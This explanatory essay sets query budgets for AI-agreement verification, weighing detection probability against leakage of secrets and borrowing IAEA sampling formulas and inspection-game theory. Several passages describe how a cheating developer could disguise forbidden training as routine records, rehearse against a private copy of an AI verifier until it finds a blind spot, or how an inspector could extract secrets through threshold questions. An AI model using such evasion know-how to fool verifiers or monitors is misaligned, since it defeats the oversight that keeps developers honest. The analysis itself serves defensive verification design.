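# Setting query budgets for verification: detection probability against leakage of secrets

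## Why each question both catches cheating and exposes secrets

A query budget is the largest number of questions that one party to an agreement may ask about another party's confidential records in a stated period. The need for one arises in verification, which means checking whether the parties are keeping the agreement. Rivals who agree to limit a dangerous technology want evidence of each other's restraint, but that evidence tends to be among the secrets they most want to keep. Each additional question makes cheating harder to hide, but the answer may also reveal information unrelated to cheating. No AI treaty with a query budget exists, though arms control treaties have long set quotas for physical inspections.

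Suppose two rival AI developers have agreed that neither will train a large model without telling the other. Each keeps a record of every job run on its computing clusters, showing the code, the data, the number of chips and the hours. In one quarter, each accumulates 10,000 records. A developer that broke the agreement would have to disguise the forbidden work, perhaps by logging it as routine service to customers and spreading it over a hundred records.

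Neither developer will let the other's engineers read its logs, so an automated verifier, an AI system or program that both have examined, reads them on the owner's premises. The developer that owns the records is the inspected party, and its rival is the verifying party. The verifying party sends in a question, such as whether the inspected party declared the job in record 4,217. The verifier compares that record with the declarations and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and this one-word answer is the only information that leaves the premises. Each developer plays both parts, since each wants to check the other. The case is imaginary, but it resembles Agentic Witnessing, a technical design in which an AI system answers short questions about private material.

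Machines have an advantage over human inspectors because people remember what they see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect code down to the byte and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires, which nobody can confirm of a human inspector. He cites work in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic demonstrated how parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations. The argument fits a short program better than an AI model, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code. A verifier that has to judge whether a disguised job was training may well need such a model, which will sometimes judge wrongly.

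Harack is also cautious about confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to shield a computation from outsiders. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A query budget addresses a different risk from this kind of theft. Even if the hardware works perfectly, the verdict has to leave the building, and it carries information with it.

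### The inspector as competitor

Of the two developers, the one asking the questions also has the most to gain from the other's secrets. This is usual between rivals. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. They were looking for one banned type of missile, but they could hardly have avoided learning how busy the factory was.

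Questions about job records can likewise both catch cheating and expose secrets. The verifying party may reasonably ask whether a possible training run used more than 20,000 chips, but the answer also helps a competitor guess when the next model will appear. The verifying party can ask in good faith and still pass the answer to its own planners.

The verifier also has to keep its questions secret. If the inspected party knew beforehand which records the verifier would open, it could put those in order and hide the forbidden work elsewhere. Harack describes the equivalent problem for tests of AI models, where a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may also contain such knowledge.

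### Checks, queries and bits

Five terms describe what happens between the two developers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check | One examination of one record, whether or not its result goes to anyone | The verifier reads record 4,217 and compares it with the declarations |
| Query | One question from the verifying party whose answer goes back to it | "Did the developer declare the job in record 4,217?" |
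| Verdict | The released answer, from a short fixed list | "True" |
| Detection probability | The chance that at least one check exposes a violation of a stated size, if there is one | If 100 of the 10,000 records hide forbidden training, one check of a random record has a 1 percent chance of exposing it |
| Leakage | What verdicts reveal about the inspected party's secrets, measured in bits | A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit if the verifying party thought both answers equally likely |

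Unless a design separates checking from answering, each check answers one query. A hundred queries therefore require reading a hundred records and releasing a hundred verdicts.

A detection probability is meaningful only for a stated size of violation. Suppose the verifier recognises every violating record it checks. If 100 of the 10,000 records are violations, a random draw of 100 records has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a draw of 300 has about a 95 percent chance. If only one record is a violation, a draw of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

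Each query returns one of four possible verdicts, so it can reveal at most two bits. The ceiling on leakage is therefore 200 bits for 100 queries and 600 bits for 300. Actual leakage is usually lower, because a verdict the verifying party already expected reveals very little. The ceiling grows in proportion to the number of queries, while detection probability levels off. Going from 100 queries to 300 triples the ceiling and adds 31 percentage points of detection probability, but the next 200 queries could add no more than five points.

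### Why the parties must fix the number beforehand

With a budget of zero questions, the verifying party can't tell a developer that keeps its word from one that cheats. With an unlimited budget, it can extract any digital secret, because every such secret is a string of ones and zeros and it can ask whether each digit in turn is a one. A one-kilobyte file takes about 8,000 questions, which a machine could ask in very little time.

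The risk from this leakage depends on the length of the secret. Extracting the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take 16 trillion yes-or-no questions, so nobody is going to steal a model this way. Finding out which of a thousand candidate training methods a rival has chosen takes only ten. Short secrets like this are much more exposed, and they can be very valuable in AI development.

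Forbidding questions unrelated to compliance would stop the verifying party from asking for the digits of a file one at a time. It could still ask whether a job used more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000, halving the range each time. Twenty such questions identify any whole number up to about a million, and each looks like a reasonable question about a training run on its own. The rules can also fix the threshold a question may use, but the number of questions still matters wherever the verifying party has some choice over what it asks.

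If the parties settled the number of queries as they went along, each request and refusal would look tactical. A verifying party that asked for fifty more queries might have a suspicion or might be looking for secrets, while an inspected party that refused might be guarding a trade secret or hiding a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that in nuclear inspection, others may presume that an uncooperative party is in violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. That presumption is fair only if the party knew how much cooperation it owed. Setting the amount in advance can also be hard. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally that arms control is rare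 because the transparency that reassures one side can endanger the other.

### Proposed agreements and how states would verify them

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the verification of AI agreements into two jobs: confirming that the declared uses of large computing clusters comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical, consisting of security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

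The verifier in the two-developer case does part of this work, since it can find a training run logged as something else in a known data centre. It can't find a run in a building that keeps no records, however many queries the verifying party has, and it may accept a forged record. A figure such as 95 percent therefore assumes that some other layer ensures the records are complete and truthful. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effect is less certain.

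*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses how feasible it is to verify a wider set of possible agreements. States could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort would make this possible, through special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for running private checks. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. For some of these agreements, they call the central political challenge a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that demonstrates compliance seems to make a state less secure.

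The two reports differ on scale. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need oversight too. That would mean more records to sample and more places to divide a forbidden run between.

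Somebody also has to define the forbidden work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt this for a limit on the computing power companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their projects and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count harmless work as restricted than let restricted work through. A vaguer rule would require more queries, since each "unsure" answer would lead to another question.

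### The limits proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) may become relative to people. Under the proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not settle where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one did not.

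Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures for pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards still more reinforcement learning.

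If developers can game a measure, somebody has to verify it from the inside. The verifier could ask, for example, whether the loss of the model in a given record is below the agreed limit. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, but if the verifier could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would locate the loss within about a thousandth of the original range. This might matter a good deal for an unreleased model, though it no longer matters much for past models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their curves.

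It is undecided who would ask the questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a joint standards body modelled on the US brokerage regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Separately, Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

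Outside evaluators already face the conflict between showing evidence and keeping secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover. Readers therefore get the conclusions with little of the best evidence and have to trust the people who saw the records, which is easier when those people work for a nonprofit than it would be if they worked for a rival.

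The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, shows how valuable answers alone can be. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), also found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. China's commerce ministry had already replied in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms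 train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports.

An inspection would involve far less data. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, so a billion tokens could carry up to 17 billion bits, while a hundred four-way verdicts can carry at most 200, which is too few to distil a model. The companies' methods are more instructive than the volumes. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over many providers and pathways so that no single provider would notice the total. A query budget would fail in the same way if a verifying party could ask through several subsidiaries or allies and nobody added up the questions.

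One defence in the advisory is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful. An inspected party cannot be allowed to do this, because a verdict it could secretly change would not be evidence. It has to protect itself by limiting the number and kinds of questions it agrees to answer.

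## From a detection goal to a number of checks

The number of checks a verifying party needs depends on how large a violation it wants to catch and how sure it wants to be of catching it. In the case of the two developers, forbidden training hides in 100 of the 10,000 job records, so the share of violating records, p, is 1 percent. A check of one random record has a probability of 1 − p, or 99 percent, of landing on an innocent one. If every draw is independent of the others, the probability that n checks all land on innocent records is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is what remains:

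detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula gives 95 percent for 300 checks, the same as before. For 100 checks it gives 63 percent, slightly below the earlier 64, because it allows the verifier to open the same record twice. Each extra check adds less than the one before because it helps only if all the earlier ones have missed. The first check adds one percentage point, the 101st adds about 0.37, and the 301st adds only 0.05.

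The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detection is roughly 3 divided by the share, so a share of 1 percent takes about 300 checks and a share of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. For a 99 percent chance, it is roughly 4.6 divided by the share. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the results for a range of sample sizes.

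| Checks | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share | Largest share a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.52% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.93% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.23% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.03% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.030% |

The last column is for a verifying party whose checks have found nothing. After 300 clean checks, it knows that a violating share above 0.99 percent would have shown up with a probability of at least 95 percent. The probability that its rival has complied may be higher or lower than that, because it also depends on how likely the rival was to cheat before the checks began. Cankaya concludes that sampling becomes useful once the verifying party can make hundreds to thousands of checks in each audit period.

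### A share or an amount

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If 1 percent of records are violations, a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one takes about 260 checks in an archive of 1,000 records, and about 300 in an archive of 10,000 or a million. The smallest archive takes slightly fewer because each innocent record the verifier rules out raises the share of violations among the rest, and 260 checks cover about a quarter of that archive.

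Verification could therefore continue to need relatively few chips as AI systems grow. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Some of the chips produce zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. At the speed researchers have measured for a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, verifiers could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.028 percent of requests were non-compliant. Producing the same number of proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as many chips.

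This works only while the share stays the same, and a forbidden project may stay the same size while the total grows. If the developer's archive grows to 100,000 records and the forbidden run still occupies 100 of them, the share falls to 0.1 percent and the number of checks needed rises to about 3,000. In Cankaya's example, 0.028 percent of 17 billion requests a day is nearly 4.8 million, and somebody would have to decide whether that many could do harm.

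A detection goal expressed as a percentage suits an agreement that limits the share of its computing a company spends on some activity. It suits a ban on training runs above a certain size much less well, because a run of that size could take up an ever smaller share of a company's records as the company grows. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and start from an amount instead, because a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however much the country owns.

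### How nuclear inspectors set a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants, under a system called safeguards, to verify that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot measure every fuel rod and canister, so they measure a random sample, whose size they calculate in four steps.

They begin with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to use in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These quantities are larger than the minimum that sustains a chain reaction because they allow for material that a state would lose in manufacturing.

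The next step is to work out how many items a state would have to tamper with to collect that much. An item that holds significantly less than its owner declares is a defect. If each canister holds 0.375 kilograms of plutonium, a state must empty 22 of them to get 8 kilograms, so the number of defects, d, is 22. The agency then chooses β, the probability of missing the diversion that it is willing to tolerate. The number of items to measure, n, out of a total of N, is:

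n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

A random sample of n items misses any given item with probability 1 − n/N. The diversion goes undetected only if the sample misses all d defective items, which happens with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

The result is slightly too large because the approximation overstates the chance of missing the diversion. When the sample leaves out one defective item, it is a little less likely to leave out the next. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the formula gives a sample at most three items larger than necessary in any case relevant to safeguards.

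The IAEA's safeguards technical manual (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items that each contain 20 kilograms of uranium. To detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items, with β at 5 percent, inspectors need to check 470 items, about 4 percent of the total. For a smaller store of 360 canisters of plutonium-bearing powder, they need to check 48, or 13 percent, because so few defects would be enough for a bomb.

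For the two developers, the forbidden training run replaces the significant quantity. Each disguised record hides a hundredth of the run, so hiding all of it takes 100 records, and d is 100. With N at 10,000 and β at 0.05, the formula gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)), or 295.1, which rounds up to 296 checks. An exact calculation gives 294, and the simpler formula, in which the verifier may draw the same record twice, gives 299. The choice of formula therefore matters far less here than the choice of d.

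### A few large defects or many small ones

A state that cheats decides how many items to tamper with. The glossary distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material is missing, from partial defects, where some fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a little is missing. If the state takes everything from a few items, the sample is less likely to include one of them, but each defect is obvious when measured. If it takes a little from many items, the sample will almost certainly include some of them, but the inspector may not notice anything wrong.

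A pond of spent reactor fuel shows how much this choice matters. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, considered 2,500 fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. To collect 8 kilograms, a state could empty four assemblies or take a single pin from each of 384. Inspectors have three instruments:

| Instrument | Time per assembly, experienced inspector | Smallest loss it reveals |
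|---|---|---|
| Viewer for the blue glow of spent fuel in water | 3 seconds | All pins missing |
| Digital version of the viewer | 1 minute | 30% of pins missing |
| Gamma-ray scanner placed around the assembly | 7 minutes | 1 pin missing |

Suppose the inspectors check 10 assemblies with the viewer, 65 with the digital version and 25 with the scanner. The state's best response is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which stays just under the digital viewer's limit. Only the 25 scans can then expose the removal, and the detection probability is 13 percent. To reach 90 percent whatever the state chooses, the inspectors would need 172 checks with the viewer, 543 with the digital version and 379 with the scanner. This would take even an experienced inspector 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

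Inspectors need fewer accurate measurements when a diversion requires tampering with many items. In the fuel plant with 12,000 items, a quick test can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. If the test reveals any shortfall above 20 percent, a state that stays below that limit has to tamper with 375 items instead of 75. Inspectors then need to measure only 96 items accurately to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, extends this to a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples. An automated verifier could likewise compare the declared and recorded chip-hours of many jobs and rerun the computation for only a few.

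A developer that cheats can also choose how many records to spread the forbidden training across. If it can fit the training into ten records, the verifier needs 2,589 checks for 95 percent detection, whereas 30 checks are enough if it needs 1,000 records. The developer should therefore use as few records as possible if the verifier always recognises forbidden training in the records it checks. If the verifier sometimes misses it, spreading the training more thinly may be safer, because each record looks more like ordinary work. For example, a verifier that recognised only one in twenty of the 1,000 records would need about 600 checks, twice as many as if the training were in 100 records that it always recognised.

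For this reason the IAEA calculates the detection probability over a wide range of diversions and reports the lowest, as Bevill, Krieger and colleagues describe in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. The usual calculation assumes that the state takes the same amount from each item, which a real state need not do. Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* and found that the effectiveness of measurements for partial defects was considerably more complicated than the assumption implies.

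### Sorting the records into groups

Inspectors also sort items into groups, called strata, that contain similar amounts of material and need similar measurements, then calculate a sample size for each group. If large and small items were grouped together, a state diverting material would take it from the large ones, while a random sample would consist mostly of small ones.

Sorting the records by job size before sampling can save many checks. Suppose that 1,000 of the developer's 10,000 records are large jobs, each able to hide a twentieth of the forbidden run, and the other 9,000 are small jobs, each able to hide only a two-hundredth. Without sorting, the verifier needs 1,392 checks to detect a run that could be hidden in as few as 20 records. With sorting, it needs 140 checks of large jobs and 134 of small ones, or 274 in all. Sorting reveals information if the verifying party sees how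 many jobs fall into each group, but the verifier could sort the records without releasing the counts.

The developer might respond by putting part of the forbidden run in each group. The IAEA's manual shows that this does not improve its chance of escaping detection, provided the sample for each group is large enough to catch the whole diversion if it all took place there. If a state takes half the goal amount from each of two groups, its chance of escaping detection in each is β^(1/2). It must escape in both, so its overall chance is the product, β. The manual tests three ways of splitting 1,500 kilograms of uranium among seven groups, and the chance of escape is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent each time, just under the intended 5 percent.

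The proof assumes that inspectors recognise every defect they measure and that a state can take a fraction of an item at a fraction of the risk. Bevill and colleagues drop both assumptions in a synthetic example of an enrichment plant with cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. Taking a full significant quantity from the enriched stock would require tampering with at least two cylinders, since each holds only 60 of the 75 kilograms needed. The state does best by taking about four fifths of the quantity from a single enriched cylinder and the rest from the depleted stock, which gives a detection probability of only 11.2 percent. Calculating each stratum separately can therefore overstate the probability of detection, and an AI agreement that sorted jobs by type would also need to consider violations that combine types.

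### Where the nuclear goals came from

The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but gives no numbers for either. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), whose technical experts advise the IAEA, was asked to supply them. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), SAGSI proposed its figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

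In a booklet on safeguards with data up to 1982, the IAEA wrote that nobody could deduce its detection goals from physical or technical axioms, and that policy had to play a part in choosing them. The agency aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent, with a false alarm probability below 5 percent. The quantities of material it aimed to detect had some basis in physics, since they matched estimates of the amount needed for one explosive device. The detection times came from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. These ranged from about a week (seven to ten days) for plutonium metal to about a year for low-enriched uranium.

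Governments also put forward numbers without much study. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, recorded that the State Department had sent a cable proposing quantities, detection probabilities and false alarm rates for discussions in Europe. The figures came mainly from the US arms control agency, and nobody had derived them through a formal study or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) described a system of technical criteria that the IAEA was still developing.

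Between 1988 and 1995, the agency wrote detailed criteria for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. It has since allowed less inspection effort at some facilities in states where it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. The 2022 glossary lists three common detection probabilities for sampling: 90 percent (high), 50 percent (medium) and 20 percent (low). For the 10,000 job records, these would require 228, 70 and 23 checks. Whether the lower levels would deter a cheat depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose.

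The probability inspectors actually achieve may be lower than the level they select. One reason, according to the glossary, is that the sample-size formula covers only the chance of selecting a defective item, which the instrument may then fail to identify. Measurement uncertainty also limits detection at plants that process material in bulk. The booklet put the usual uncertainty at about 1 percent of the material measured or sampled, which at a large plant can exceed a significant quantity. At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, the agency had to accept a goal of up to five significant quantities. It argued that this was tolerable because a state would still have to enrich the material or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors further chances to notice. The agency also had no method for combining the results of accounting with those of cameras and seals into one overall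 detection probability.

Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reported the group's estimate that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. If the goal were 1 kilogram of plutonium rather than 8, inspectors using the manual's formula would have to check 243 of the 360 canisters of powder instead of 48. Cochran also wrote that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because resources were limited and member states resisted them. In his view, a country with a large commercial reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month without detection, because the amount would fall within the plant's normal accounting error.

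It has also become harder for outsiders to judge how well the agency does. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017) complained that the agency's annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met the minimum goals for quantity and timeliness. The agency still required inspectors to meet those goals at individual facilities and in each state.

The method can still be useful for AI despite these weaknesses, since the agency planned inspections around provisional figures for decades. But the weaknesses suggest that an AI agreement should treat the planned detection probability as an upper limit, and publish the inspections' results as well as their targets.

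### When the verifier misses a violation

Cankaya's table, like the sample sizes for the job records, assumes that a check of a violating record always exposes it. An AI model reading a disguised training job will sometimes be fooled. The glossary handles this by separating the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it. If m is the miss rate, only a fraction 1 − m of the violating records can produce a finding, and the formula becomes:

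detection probability = 1 − (1 − p(1 − m))^n

If the verifier misses one violating record in three, the share of records in which it would find a violation falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, and 300 checks give a detection probability of 87 percent instead of 95 percent. To get back to 95 percent, the verifying party needs 448 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly the original number divided by 1 − m, where m is the miss rate, so a miss rate of 50 percent doubles it and a miss rate of 90 percent multiplies it by ten. More checking could therefore make up for an unreliable verifier, but it would take up much more of the query budget if every check used a query.

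Extra checks can make up for the verifier's mistakes only if those mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-three chance that the developer has found a disguise that fools the verifier every time, and that otherwise the verifier recognises every violating record. The miss rate for a single check is still one third, but 448 checks now give a detection probability of only 66 percent, and no number of checks can raise it above 67 percent. After several hundred clean results, the verifying party might feel confident even though the developer had found a disguise that works.

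Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction between random and systematic errors. According to the glossary, repeating a measurement reduces the effect of random errors because they tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce the effect of systematic errors, which stay the same throughout the series. The fuel pond is an extreme example, since repeated looks through the blue-glow viewer would never reveal a single missing pin. Lu and colleagues assume systematic errors in their main method and treat random errors as the less conservative case. Assuming systematic errors also seems sensible for an AI verifier that has not faced a determined cheat.

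Having the verifier reread a record raises a similar problem. If its mistakes were independent, a second reading would cut the miss rate from one third to one ninth. But if half of its misses come from disguises it can never detect, a second reading cuts the miss rate only to 20 percent, and further readings cannot bring it below about 17 percent. Even with independent mistakes, reading new records is more efficient. A 95 percent chance of detection takes 672 readings if the verifier reads each of 336 records twice, but only 448 if it reads each record once.

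A shared blind spot is also more likely with an AI verifier than with a faulty instrument, because a cheat can search for one. Both developers have examined the verifier, so either could run a copy in private and try disguises until one worked. Cankaya warns that an attacker could rehearse on a replica of the whole verification system and use only the methods that proved reliable. The parties could estimate the miss rate by planting fake violations among the records, much as nuclear inspectors estimate systematic error by measuring reference standards. But the planted violations would probably not include the disguise the cheat had found.

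One defence is to use verifiers that fail in different ways. Cankaya proposes at least three computing systems, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the verifying party and one by a third party, which compare results before releasing anything. They would need independently sourced components and little shared code, or one flaw could defeat them all. For the same reason, two AI models from different developers should be better than two readings by one model, although models trained on largely the same data may still share some weaknesses. A second model would also add its own false alarms.

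The verifying party can also keep the option of checking again later. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network record a hash of all the traffic they see, and the inspected party keeps the data. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Years later, the verifying party could ask for a new check of an old sample with better software. A cheat would then need a disguise that fools both present and future verifiers, and it could not test the disguise against the future ones in advance.

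### What AI agreements lack

The nuclear formula needs three inputs: the number of items, the tolerated probability of missing a violation, and the number of defects that make up a significant quantity. An AI agreement could use the IAEA's tolerated probability, but it would need its own values for the other two.

Counting the items requires a complete list of them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 of the agency's tools. The counterpart to a nuclear plant's itemised inventory would be a confidential list of the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to make developers submit one. Job records raise the same difficulty, and two rivals that agreed to inspect each other would have to make keeping a complete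 list a duty under their agreement.

An AI equivalent of the significant quantity is even harder to define. Cankaya asks what scale of covert evasion would be consequential, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs or just one. It is also unclear how to count reinforcement learning or inference (running a trained model). Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips working for several months is a possible starting point, but it describes the work they chose to consider, and governments have not agreed that this amount is dangerous.

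Applied to the 10,000 records, the IAEA's formula shows how much depends on the answer:

| Violating records needed for a significant violation | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Raising the detection probability from 50 to 95 percent multiplies the number of checks by about four when a violation involves 100 records. Reducing the smallest violation the checks must detect from 100 records to ten multiplies it by almost nine. The definition of a violation would therefore affect how many secrets the parties had to expose much more than the choice between 90 and 95 percent detection.

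The definition would probably not last as long as the nuclear one either. The IAEA's figure for plutonium was 8 kilograms in both 1982 and 2022. If developers find ways to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, an agreement that fixed its significant quantity in chip-hours would have to cut that figure to a tenth. A forbidden run that once took 100 records would then take ten, and 296 checks would have only about a 26 percent chance of catching it.

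## How many inspections deter a party that plans around them

The verifying party can calculate from a sample size how likely it is to find a violation that is already in the records, but not whether its rival will choose to commit one. A rival that knows the query budget can weigh the gain from a violation against the risk of detection, and it can wait until that risk is low. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, argue that inspectors need game theory as well as standard statistics when a state may plan its violation. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses when to inspect, the inspected party chooses whether and when to commit a violation, and each takes account of what the other is likely to do.

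### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a party gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses f if the verifying party catches it, both compared with what it would have had by complying. If the detection probability is P, cheating brings it an average of

(1 − P)g − Pf

A party's expected gain from cheating is zero when the detection probability P equals g/(g + f), where g is what it gains if undetected and f is what it loses if caught. Above this deterrence threshold, the party does better by complying. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control treaties in general. The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so it is 50 percent for a party that stands to gain as much as it could lose.

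The threshold can be low. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time and 1.0 if the rival catches it. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. If the two developers had the same payoffs, 39 checks of the 10,000 job records would be enough to deter a forbidden run spread over 100 of them.

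Suppose a developer values a secret training run at nine times what it would lose if its rival found out. Deterring it takes a 90 percent chance of detection, which requires 228 checks. The nuclear inspectorate's "low" detection probability of 20 percent deters only a party that would lose at least four times as much if caught as it would gain if not.

A detection probability that deters cheating may be far too low to stop a party that cheats anyway. At the deterrence threshold in Gan's example, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most either country would agree to pay for.

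Avenhaus also applies this reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket pays nothing if not caught, and pays the fine instead of the fare if caught. The threshold inspection rate is therefore the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty should be enough. Munich's figures roughly followed this rule, and in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus says this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

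### Dresher's game

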